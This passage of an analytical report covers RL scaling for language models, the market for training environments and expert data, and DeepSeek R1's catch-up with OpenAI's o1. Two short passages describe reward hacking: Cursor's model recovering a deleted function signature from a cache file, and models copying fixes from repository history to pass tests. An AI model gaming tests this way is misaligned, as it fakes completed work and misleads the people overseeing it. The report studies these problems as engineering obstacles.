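Here *C* is the compute used for RL, and *R(C)* is the pass rate, the share of attempts at the test problems that succeed. *R₀* is the pass rate before RL, and *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

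In their longest run, the ceiling was 0.645, *C_mid* was 10,909 GPU-hours and *B* was 1.70. After 20,000 GPU-hours, *C_mid ÷ C* is 0.545, which gives 0.357 when raised to the power of 1.70. The model has then made 1 ÷ 1.357, or 74 percent, of its possible gain. The table repeats this calculation for successive doublings of compute and converts the gains into pass rates, assuming that the model solved 25 percent of the problems before RL.

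| GPU-hours of RL | Share of possible gain | Pass rate, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 43% |
| 20,000 | 74% | 54% |
| 40,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 97% | 63% |

Doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 hours adds 10 percentage points, while doubling from 40,000 to 80,000 takes eight times as many additional hours and adds 2 to 3 points. A leader near the top of its curve therefore gains little from more compute, and a follower with the same base model, tasks and method could get almost as far with half the compute.

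Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, and the next 50,000 followed the prediction closely. Three repeated runs of their recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

It isn't clear that frontier developers are near such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of scaling laws, puts the plateau so late in training that most developers with limited compute never reach it. Several 2026 studies therefore use a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the measured part of the curve almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the measured compute in maths and less so in coding and planning. Neither law is much use for predicting the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

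The ceiling can also move, because the curve holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues raised it in several ways:

- A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.
- Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway.
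- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. In the final recipe it made little difference to the small model.

Some methods that looked better in short runs levelled off at lower performance, so a developer may need long and expensive trials to choose well. That favours companies with plenty of research compute until somebody publishes which methods work best, as Khatri and colleagues did.

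A better base model helps for the same reason Scout did. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that when Cursor improved the model's text prediction before RL, the model also performed better after RL. This gives developers a reason to return to pretraining once RL on an old base starts to yield smaller gains.

New tasks also help. During RL, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. For some of them, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this, so making tasks automatically still took careful engineering.

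### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord argues that this kind of progress will soon become too expensive. RL makes a model better at a given length of answer, and it teaches the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord found that longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement in the early reasoning models. In one example, the reasoning became about 30 times as long.

A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Ord estimates that the early reasoning models cost only about 1 percent more to train than their base models. But getting their best results could cost 30 times as much per answer.

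Ord then compared the two ways of using compute, based on charts that OpenAI published with o1 showing scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more compute to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through RL would take 10,000 times more compute. In a later OpenAI chart, scores rose similarly, from about 26 to 88 percent, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

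Each whole-number GPT generation up to GPT-4 had about 100 times more pretraining than the one before. Earlier research suggests that a model needs about 1,000 times more compute when it is used to match such a jump. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as that, so Ord concludes that matching the jump with RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Developers had already managed about a millionfold increase by October 2025, at a cost of no more than double the original training bill, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would be impossible in the foreseeable future.

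Ord thought a further tenfold increase in RL could produce one more jump beyond GPT-5, but expected cheap scaling to end there. Ord also believed pretraining had stalled, which left longer reasoning as the only remaining way to scale. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's academic version of the argument, concludes that most future gains from RL will require ever longer reasoning, which makes models more expensive to use.

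### Epoch AI's reply, and the evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, and that RL opens up new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. Its main objection is that the cost of any given level of capability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year.

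The cost of solving roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell less than the token count. Developers achieve such savings with smaller models, shorter reasoning, better serving software and cheaper chips. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

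Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also make RL more efficient. Performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri and colleagues' recipe as with an older method, though at far smaller scales than o1 or o3.

The results from 2026 support parts of both arguments. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. 第一财经 also reports that Astra completes many tasks with less written reasoning. Astra's higher score in less time is hard to reconcile with the view that longer reasoning is the only remaining way to improve models.

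But Astra also had OpenAI's largest pretraining run, so the improvement may owe as much to the new base model as to RL. If so, Ord's estimate for RL would still stand, but the argument's claim that pretraining had stalled would be weaker. The OSWorld times come from simulations and don't measure cost in dollars.

Composer 2.5's pricing supports Epoch AI's point about cost. Cursor's tool with the fast version of the model cost $0.44 per task on the coding index and scored four points lower than Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, which cost $4.14. These are customer prices and may not reflect what each company spends. Hardware is also helping. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

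The figures for Grok 4 and Composer show that Ord was right that RL could not keep growing at almost no extra cost. The 10,000-fold figure remains uncertain because no frontier developer has published a curve that separates the effect of RL from the effects of improvements in the base model, the tasks and the method.

Falling costs also make it cheaper to follow the leader. If the cost of a given capability falls five to ten times a year, a developer that arrives seven months after the leader can offer the same capability for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of its original cost. The leader keeps paying the higher price for the newest capabilities.

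## The market for training tasks and expert data

More chips are of little use for RL unless the model has worthwhile tasks to practise on. Barber and Denain describe a new industry that builds RL environments and writes the tasks for them. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

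Later reports contain more about what sellers earned than about what Anthropic paid. The most detailed figures are for Mercor, an American company that recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent of that revenue, or roughly $560 million, came from AI model developers. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

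About two-thirds of that revenue goes to the experts. Dina (2026) warns investors in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor's headline revenue is a gross figure, but gross revenue is the right measure for estimating what developers spend.

Estimates of what buyers spend are rougher. *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？* (黄, 2026) cites an estimate by Handshake, another seller, that several leading AI companies spend close to $1 billion a year on human data. The figure could be per company or combined, but Mercor's revenue alone makes a combined total implausible. ForkLog reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. Spending of around $1 billion a year therefore looks realistic for a leading American developer, but that covers all expert data, while Anthropic's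 discussions were about environments alone.

### Inside a coding environment

Developers want coding environments more than any other kind. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains how to build one from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The public project SWE-rebench started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to existing programs. It kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests.

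For each fix, the builder recreates the program as it was just beforehand, inside a container, an isolated copy of the software with everything it needs to run. The model is given a description of the problem and can read files, edit code and run commands. The grader then runs the programmer's own tests. An attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still do.

Before any model attempts a task, the builder checks it by running the tests without the fix, and at least one must fail. The builder then applies the programmer's fix, which must make every failed test pass without breaking any other. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5 percent of the original changes.

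A model can still earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The copied program may come with its full history, including later versions with the bug fixed. A model can copy the fix from there and pass every test, so training would reward looking up answers rather than repairing code. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

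The opposite error is a task that no honest attempt can solve. If a model always fails a task, the builder can check that it is solvable by asking another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Such errors are common even in well-known collections. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人.

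Office work needs more human judgment. An environment might be a copy of Excel, and one task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Finance professionals or other specialists write the tasks, the expected solutions and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria that another model can use to score the result.

### Prices and sellers

Most of the available prices come from interviews and press reports. The dollar equivalents of the Chinese prices use about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

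| What the developer buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Very complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely | Barber and Denain |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with one seller | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
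| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions in an app, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | 硅星人 |
| Record of a complete piece of work, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 硅星人 |

Much of the price of a task pays for expert time. ForkLog reports that about a fifth of the contractors at Labelbox, another seller, earn more than $90 an hour. If an expert received two-thirds of the price of a $2,000 task, as at Mercor, that would pay for about 15 hours of work at $90 an hour.

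At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. If the developer paid five times as much per task for exclusivity, it would get 100,000. That is close to the 105,000 tasks in Olmo 3 Think's RL stage, though most of Olmo's were far simpler.

The established sellers include Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to deal mainly in human-labelled data and now offer environments too. Kourabi and Patel believe Surge's revenue is close to $1 billion a year. They also count more than 35 startups that sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. One of these startups, Fleet, copies popular apps. Its annualised revenue grew from $1 million to more than $60 million within months, according to a person with knowledge of its funding talks who spoke to The Information.

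Developers differ in how they buy. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer, probably because it wants many sellers competing on price. OpenAI uses fewer sellers but spends more in total, and is building its own data team to avoid paying sellers' margins. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying. The venture investor Jennifer Li told TechCrunch that the large developers build environments themselves but still turn to outside sellers because the work is so complex, Shafaq News reports.

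### Kang's estimate that human data costs more than compute

The computer scientists Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang argue that these purchases already cost more than the computing in a training run. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compare two totals for 2024:

*ratio = revenue of the main data sellers ÷ compute cost of training leading models*

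The ratio is about 3.1. Its numerator is the total estimated revenue of companies such as Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and its denominator is the total reported compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

The two totals don't cover the same activity. Sellers' revenue includes data for experiments, tests and unreleased models, as well as sales to other customers. The compute total covers only the final training runs of the listed models, and Zhu and Kang say that they leave out earlier research. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for three companies, counting all research compute would lower the ratio from 3.1 to between 0.3 and 0.7.

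Other errors make the ratio too low. Zhu and Kang leave out the developers' own data teams. They also cite Bloomberg's figure of $870 million for Scale's 2024 revenue, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

Their claim that data costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 is harder to accept. They attribute the rise largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million, but an extra $99 million could not multiply a total that includes Scale's $870 million by anything like 88. The figure is probably an average of the sellers' separate growth rates.

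Zhu and Kang also look at two individual models. MiniMax trained M1 on about 140,000 RL samples with roughly $500,000 of compute. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 samples at the same price would cost $60,000, against $360 of compute. Even if $100 is far too high, MiniMax's data would cost more than its compute at any price above $3.57 a sample. But Zhu and Kang don't know that MiniMax paid people for the samples. If it took them from public collections or another model's answers, the data could have cost much less.

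At the frontier, however, compute for RL may cost more than the tasks. Mechanize, which sells coding environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL, more than the typical price of the task. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this estimate, because it implies that cheap, poor tasks waste expensive compute. For comparison, the RL stage of Olmo 3 Think used less than $2 of compute per task.

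Kang's narrow claim could still be right. OpenAI's reported data budget for 2025 was about $1 billion. That is about twice the $480 million that Denain and Wu's estimate implies for final runs under OpenAI's 2024 budget, but only about a ninth of the $9 billion projected for research compute in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $19 billion on all compute in the first nine months of 2026, so the full $1 billion it had discussed would have been a small addition.

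### How long a data advantage lasts

If everyone can buy the same tasks, they give nobody a lead for long. A developer can pay for exclusive rights, and Anthropic often does with new sellers. The fourfold to fivefold premium suggests that sellers expect about four or five buyers for a good environment. But exclusivity covers only the finished product. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic sometimes advises its sellers on how to build environments. A seller could use what it learns in work for the next customer.

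Private user data is harder to copy. Cursor can turn its customers' coding sessions into training tasks, and Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets. Google has been slow to train on this data. Kourabi and Patel attribute the delay more to internal politics than to technical difficulty. Google has also made its products harder to scrape, so that rivals have more trouble building copies of them.

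Even this kind of data can be bought. According to 硅星人, the founder of a profitable Chinese app asked contacts at DeepSeek for advice about models, and they said that selling the app's data would be a better business. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed startups just for their private code, which can supply tasks no rival has seen.

Tasks go out of use quickly because developers drop them once a model solves them too often. The simulated software lasts longer. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, and can reuse them with new tasks to train later models. It also keeps records of old attempts and feeds them back into training. A developer that started early therefore has a stock of software, records and tested graders that a newcomer would need time to build.

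Automation reduces the value of that stock. SWE-smith, a public method, creates coding tasks by adding bugs to a working program, either with a language model or through mechanical changes such as swapping the two branches of an if/else statement. It keeps a bug if it makes at least one existing test fail. A follower can produce large numbers of tasks this way without hiring an expert for each one. The method works less well where no test exists. Models can write rubrics for such work, but Kourabi and Patel found that developers still relied mostly on people.

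The sellers also spread what they learn. Mercor serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November 2026, when it raised $750 million, its chief executive Brendan Foody announced that developers of open models and large companies were adopting what Mercor had built for the leading developers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) presents this as a benefit of working with many customers, but it is a risk for a developer trying to protect a lead.

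Developers know that a purchase order alone can reveal a research plan. After Meta invested in Scale AI and absorbed much of it, other developers largely stopped buying from Scale, because Meta might have learned which data they wanted most. Barber and Denain list secrecy about training priorities among the reasons developers build environments themselves.

A follower that obtains the same tasks may still get less from them. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Followers may also lack the compute. At Mechanize's $2,400 per task, RL on 100,000 tasks would cost $240 million, more than either MiniMax or Z.ai disclosed spending on research compute in a year. A lead in data is likely to last longest when the developer also has more chips.

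### Do Chinese developers build their own?

A common account is that Chinese developers make most of their training tasks themselves because the tasks sold by outside companies are poor. It comes from Nathan Lambert, an American researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who visited many of the leading Chinese developers and published *Notes from inside China's AI labs* on Interconnects in May 2026. Lambert asked the developers whether they bought training environments from American companies or whether China had a similar industry. They replied that the available data was relatively poor and that building their own was often better. Their researchers spent a lot of time on environments themselves, and ByteDance and Alibaba also had in-house labelling teams.

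This is first-hand evidence of what Chinese researchers said. Lambert's American figures, more than $10 million for a single environment and hundreds of millions a year in total, are hearsay from before the trip. The first figure is over 30 times the highest environment price in Barber and Denain's interviews, though an environment at that price might include thousands of tasks. A blog post by tomwong001 repeats the whole passage in nearly the same words but gives $1 million per environment. It looks like a retelling with a changed number, so it isn't independent evidence.

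Other reports describe much more buying. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that they believed Surge was selling to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to its environments had done much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Lambert visited both companies a few months later. In November, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers many kinds of data work, and nobody has estimated how much of it goes to RL environments. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers.

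ByteDance is the clearest exception to Lambert's account. Over about 18 months, it went from relying on its own data to buying large amounts at high prices, according to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). Z Finance says this is partly because ByteDance decided not to train on other companies' model outputs, which can replace some bought data. In August 2026, ByteDance made AI data a top-level department. Investors have noticed the demand. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly raising about $300 million in September at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba expected to lead the round.

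The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lambert spoke mainly to researchers, who often saw the business side as someone else's concern and may not have known everything their companies bought. Buyers also support the complaints about quality. Chinese developers seem to be buying more even though they trust sellers less. 硅星人 reports that they now train models with and without a seller's data to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted some sellers after finding the data a mess.

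Chinese companies still appear to spend much less than American ones. Forbes's $500 million figure averages about $83 million per company, roughly a twelfth of the $1 billion a year that Handshake's estimate suggests for a leading AI company. The gap is probably smaller than that, because the Chinese figure excludes spending on domestic sellers and on researchers who build environments themselves.

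## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: how a four-month head start closed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the finished o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek also published its method and, later, the training cost, so this catch-up is unusually well documented.

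| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | 69 |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 84 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3, the base for R1 (DeepSeek) | 105 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |

The four-month figure is measured from OpenAI's preview to DeepSeek's finished model. The two previews came ten weeks apart, and the finished models came less than seven weeks apart. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its preview matched o1-preview, but only on two mathematics tests. DeepSeek's preview had fewer parameters than R1, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek therefore had a smaller reasoning model working before V3 came out, which helps explain how it could release R1 only 25 days after V3.

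Comparing release dates understates OpenAI's lead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, also gave scores for the unreleased o1. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems and o1-preview solved 45 percent. OpenAI therefore had a model close to R1's level in mathematics at least four months before R1 appeared.

### OpenAI's private head start

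OpenAI had been working on reasoning for years by then. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company began developing the idea seriously in 2021. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* mentions a project from the same year, codenamed GPT-Zero, which OpenAI has not confirmed. In 2022, a team called MathGen was teaching models to solve high school competition problems, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*. In November 2023, after questions from Reuters, OpenAI told its staff about a project called Q* that could reportedly pass basic mathematics tests (Fortune, 2023). Q* was probably part of the same research.

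The private head start was therefore closer to three years than four months. DeepSeek didn't need three years to catch up, partly because OpenAI spent much of its time on failed ideas that a follower could skip. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says a lot of the earlier research didn't work out. Lightman recalls building several specialised systems for mathematics before a more general method beat them all.

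Better base models also made it easier to start later. Brown told Latent Space that the same training would have gained almost nothing on a model as weak as GPT-2. Some of OpenAI's early work had to wait for stronger base models, and DeepSeek had one by late 2024.

The announcement gave rivals useful information. Brown describes a colleague who knew about the method, thought OpenAI was making too much of it, and left for a competitor before o1 was released. When o1 came out, people at the competitor saw that it was important and changed their whole research agenda. OpenAI had kept the training details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it had shown that scores kept rising with more RL and with longer reasoning, so rivals knew where to spend their money.

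DeepSeek also had earlier work to build on in September 2024. Its researchers had published the RL method they would use for R1 in February of that year, in a paper on mathematics. It is unknown how long they had been trying to build a reasoning model, so four months is not a reliable estimate of how long the work took. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) also mentions a dispute over whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs.

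### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without examples

DeepSeek built two reasoning models on V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The first model, R1-Zero, was a test of how far RL could go without supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team skipped this step because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find.

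In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program gave credit for a correct answer and for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared each attempt with its group's average, as Olmo's method did, but also divided by the standard deviation:

*weight of an attempt = (its score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

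Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it counts +3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to rare successes on hard questions. The method also limits how much each update can change the model, which keeps training stable.

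An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO doesn't need the second model, which saves memory and computing. When Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on a small model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO made the training cheaper and easier, but a rival could probably have got similar results without it.

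R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. As training went on, the model reasoned at greater length and more often checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it often failed to follow instructions. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

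1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. The team selected correct, readable solutions by R1-Zero, and people and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style.
2. RL on checkable questions, with an added reward for reasoning in a single language.
3. Fine-tuning on selected outputs. The stage-two model answered each question several times, and the team kept about 600,000 correct answers. They added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
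4. RL on a mixture of checkable questions and general requests, with reward models scoring the general ones.

DeepSeek used the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in stage four. When it trained longer with the helpfulness reward model, the scores from that model kept rising while the model being trained did worse in programming contests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
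|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, contest rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions, % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers, % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already did nearly as well as R1 on AIME. The four stages produced much larger gains in programming, following instructions and writing answers that a judge preferred.

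The RL stages used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Many came from exams, contests and the web, so a rival could have assembled a similar set without spending much on expert data. DeepSeek also released R1's weights under a licence that let others train on its outputs. OpenAI's secrecy had protected the method for only a few months, and the AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on RL for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

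### What R1 cost

According to CTV News, DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* breaks down the cost, using an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H800 chip.

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
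| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero took 198 hours to train on 512 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours. DeepSeek says the base model, V3, cost about $6 million to train, so the reasoning stage added only about 5 percent to that cost. The reasoning stage also cost less than the $1 million to $34 million that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for post-training one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

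The $294,000 leaves out the experiments that made the final runs possible, including DeepSeek's first trials of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. The table also lists no costs for staff, for the people who rewrote and checked examples, or for approaches that failed. If DeepSeek needed 10 to 34 hours of trials for each hour of the final runs, as the Olmo team did, the trials would have cost another $3 million to $10 million.

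The $6 million for V3 has the same limitation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it covers only the training of one model, and that DeepSeek's research as a whole cost much more. He cites an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. The 512 chips that trained R1 would have been about 1 percent of them.

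### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek took its scores for the December version of o1 from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. The September scores in the table come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | o1-preview, September | o1, September | o1, December | R1, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, contest rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
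| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science, % | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software, % | – | – | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code, % | – | – | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA, factual recall, % | – | – | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The two companies ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little. On AIME, for example, R1's advantage over the December o1 was less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question exam. R1 had caught up with o1 in contest mathematics and programming less than seven weeks after o1's release. In graduate-level science, it still scored slightly below o1-preview, so it was more than four months behind.

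R1 trailed o1 most in factual recall, which longer reasoning does little to improve. It was also weaker at editing code. Guo and colleagues write that they had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. DeepSeek had caught up most on tasks where RL was quick and grading was easy.

R1 caught up with o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI had released at the time, but OpenAI had already built a better successor, o3. It announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

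### Amodei's argument that the advantage would return

Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after R1's release, to argue that the United States should keep restricting chip sales to China. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the question. But he also made a prediction that can be checked against later events.

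Amodei starts from the observation that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training them. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He estimates that better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching each level about fourfold each year. Companies put the savings into better models, so their spending keeps rising.

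Occasionally developers find a new kind of training to scale up, and RL for reasoning was one. In early 2025 every developer was still spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and wrote that it would "rapidly cease" as companies raised their RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. The companies with the most chips would then pull ahead again.

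Amodei considered V3 more impressive than R1, which he said "essentially replicates" o1, and guessed that R1 had been very cheap to produce once V3 existed. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, which supports his guess. Anthropic had more money than DeepSeek but didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025, so compute did not yet decide which developers released reasoning models first.

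That could change quickly, since three tenfold increases would bring the same $294,000 cost to $294 million. RL soon grew very large at some companies, including xAI with Grok 4 and Cursor with its Composer models.

Amodei's estimate of falling costs also gives a rough idea of how long the resulting leads might be. If two developers use equally efficient methods and neither adds chips, the one with less compute must wait for costs to fall before it can match the leader's current model:

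*lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(4)*

By this formula, a follower with a third of the leader's compute would be nine or ten months behind, and one with a tenth would be 20 months behind. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as a major American developer, which implies a lag of six to ten months. That is close to his estimate that V3 trailed American models by seven to ten months. The match could be a coincidence, and lags would be shorter if both developers were adding chips. Still, Amodei's argument implies that the lag should grow if the leader's compute advantage grows.

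### The reply from algorithmic efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success. It argues that the chip restrictions may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with few chips find ways to use them more efficiently. On this view, a follower can keep pace even if the leader's compute advantage grows.

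For that to happen, the follower's methods have to improve faster than the leader's. Suppose the follower becomes six times more efficient each year and the leader four times. The follower then gains on the leader by a factor of 1.5 a year, which offsets a threefold compute disadvantage in just under three years. But if the leader's compute advantage doubles every year, the follower falls further behind even though its methods improve faster.

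The follower also has to keep its improvements from the leader, or at least use them first. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's innovations that they had not already discovered, and to apply them with more chips. DeepSeek made this easier by publishing them. Amodei disputed that scarcity had driven the innovations, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. The efficiency argument is stronger if extra compute helps the leader little, as it did near the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments.

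McGrew expected the easy improvements in reasoning to run out and later ones to be harder for outsiders to see. The first version of o1 couldn't use tools such as web search while it reasoned. Adding them was an obvious next step, but it still took OpenAI about six months. If later advances are less obvious, leads might also grow because followers lack the know-how, even if they have plenty of chips.

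### What would tell the arguments apart

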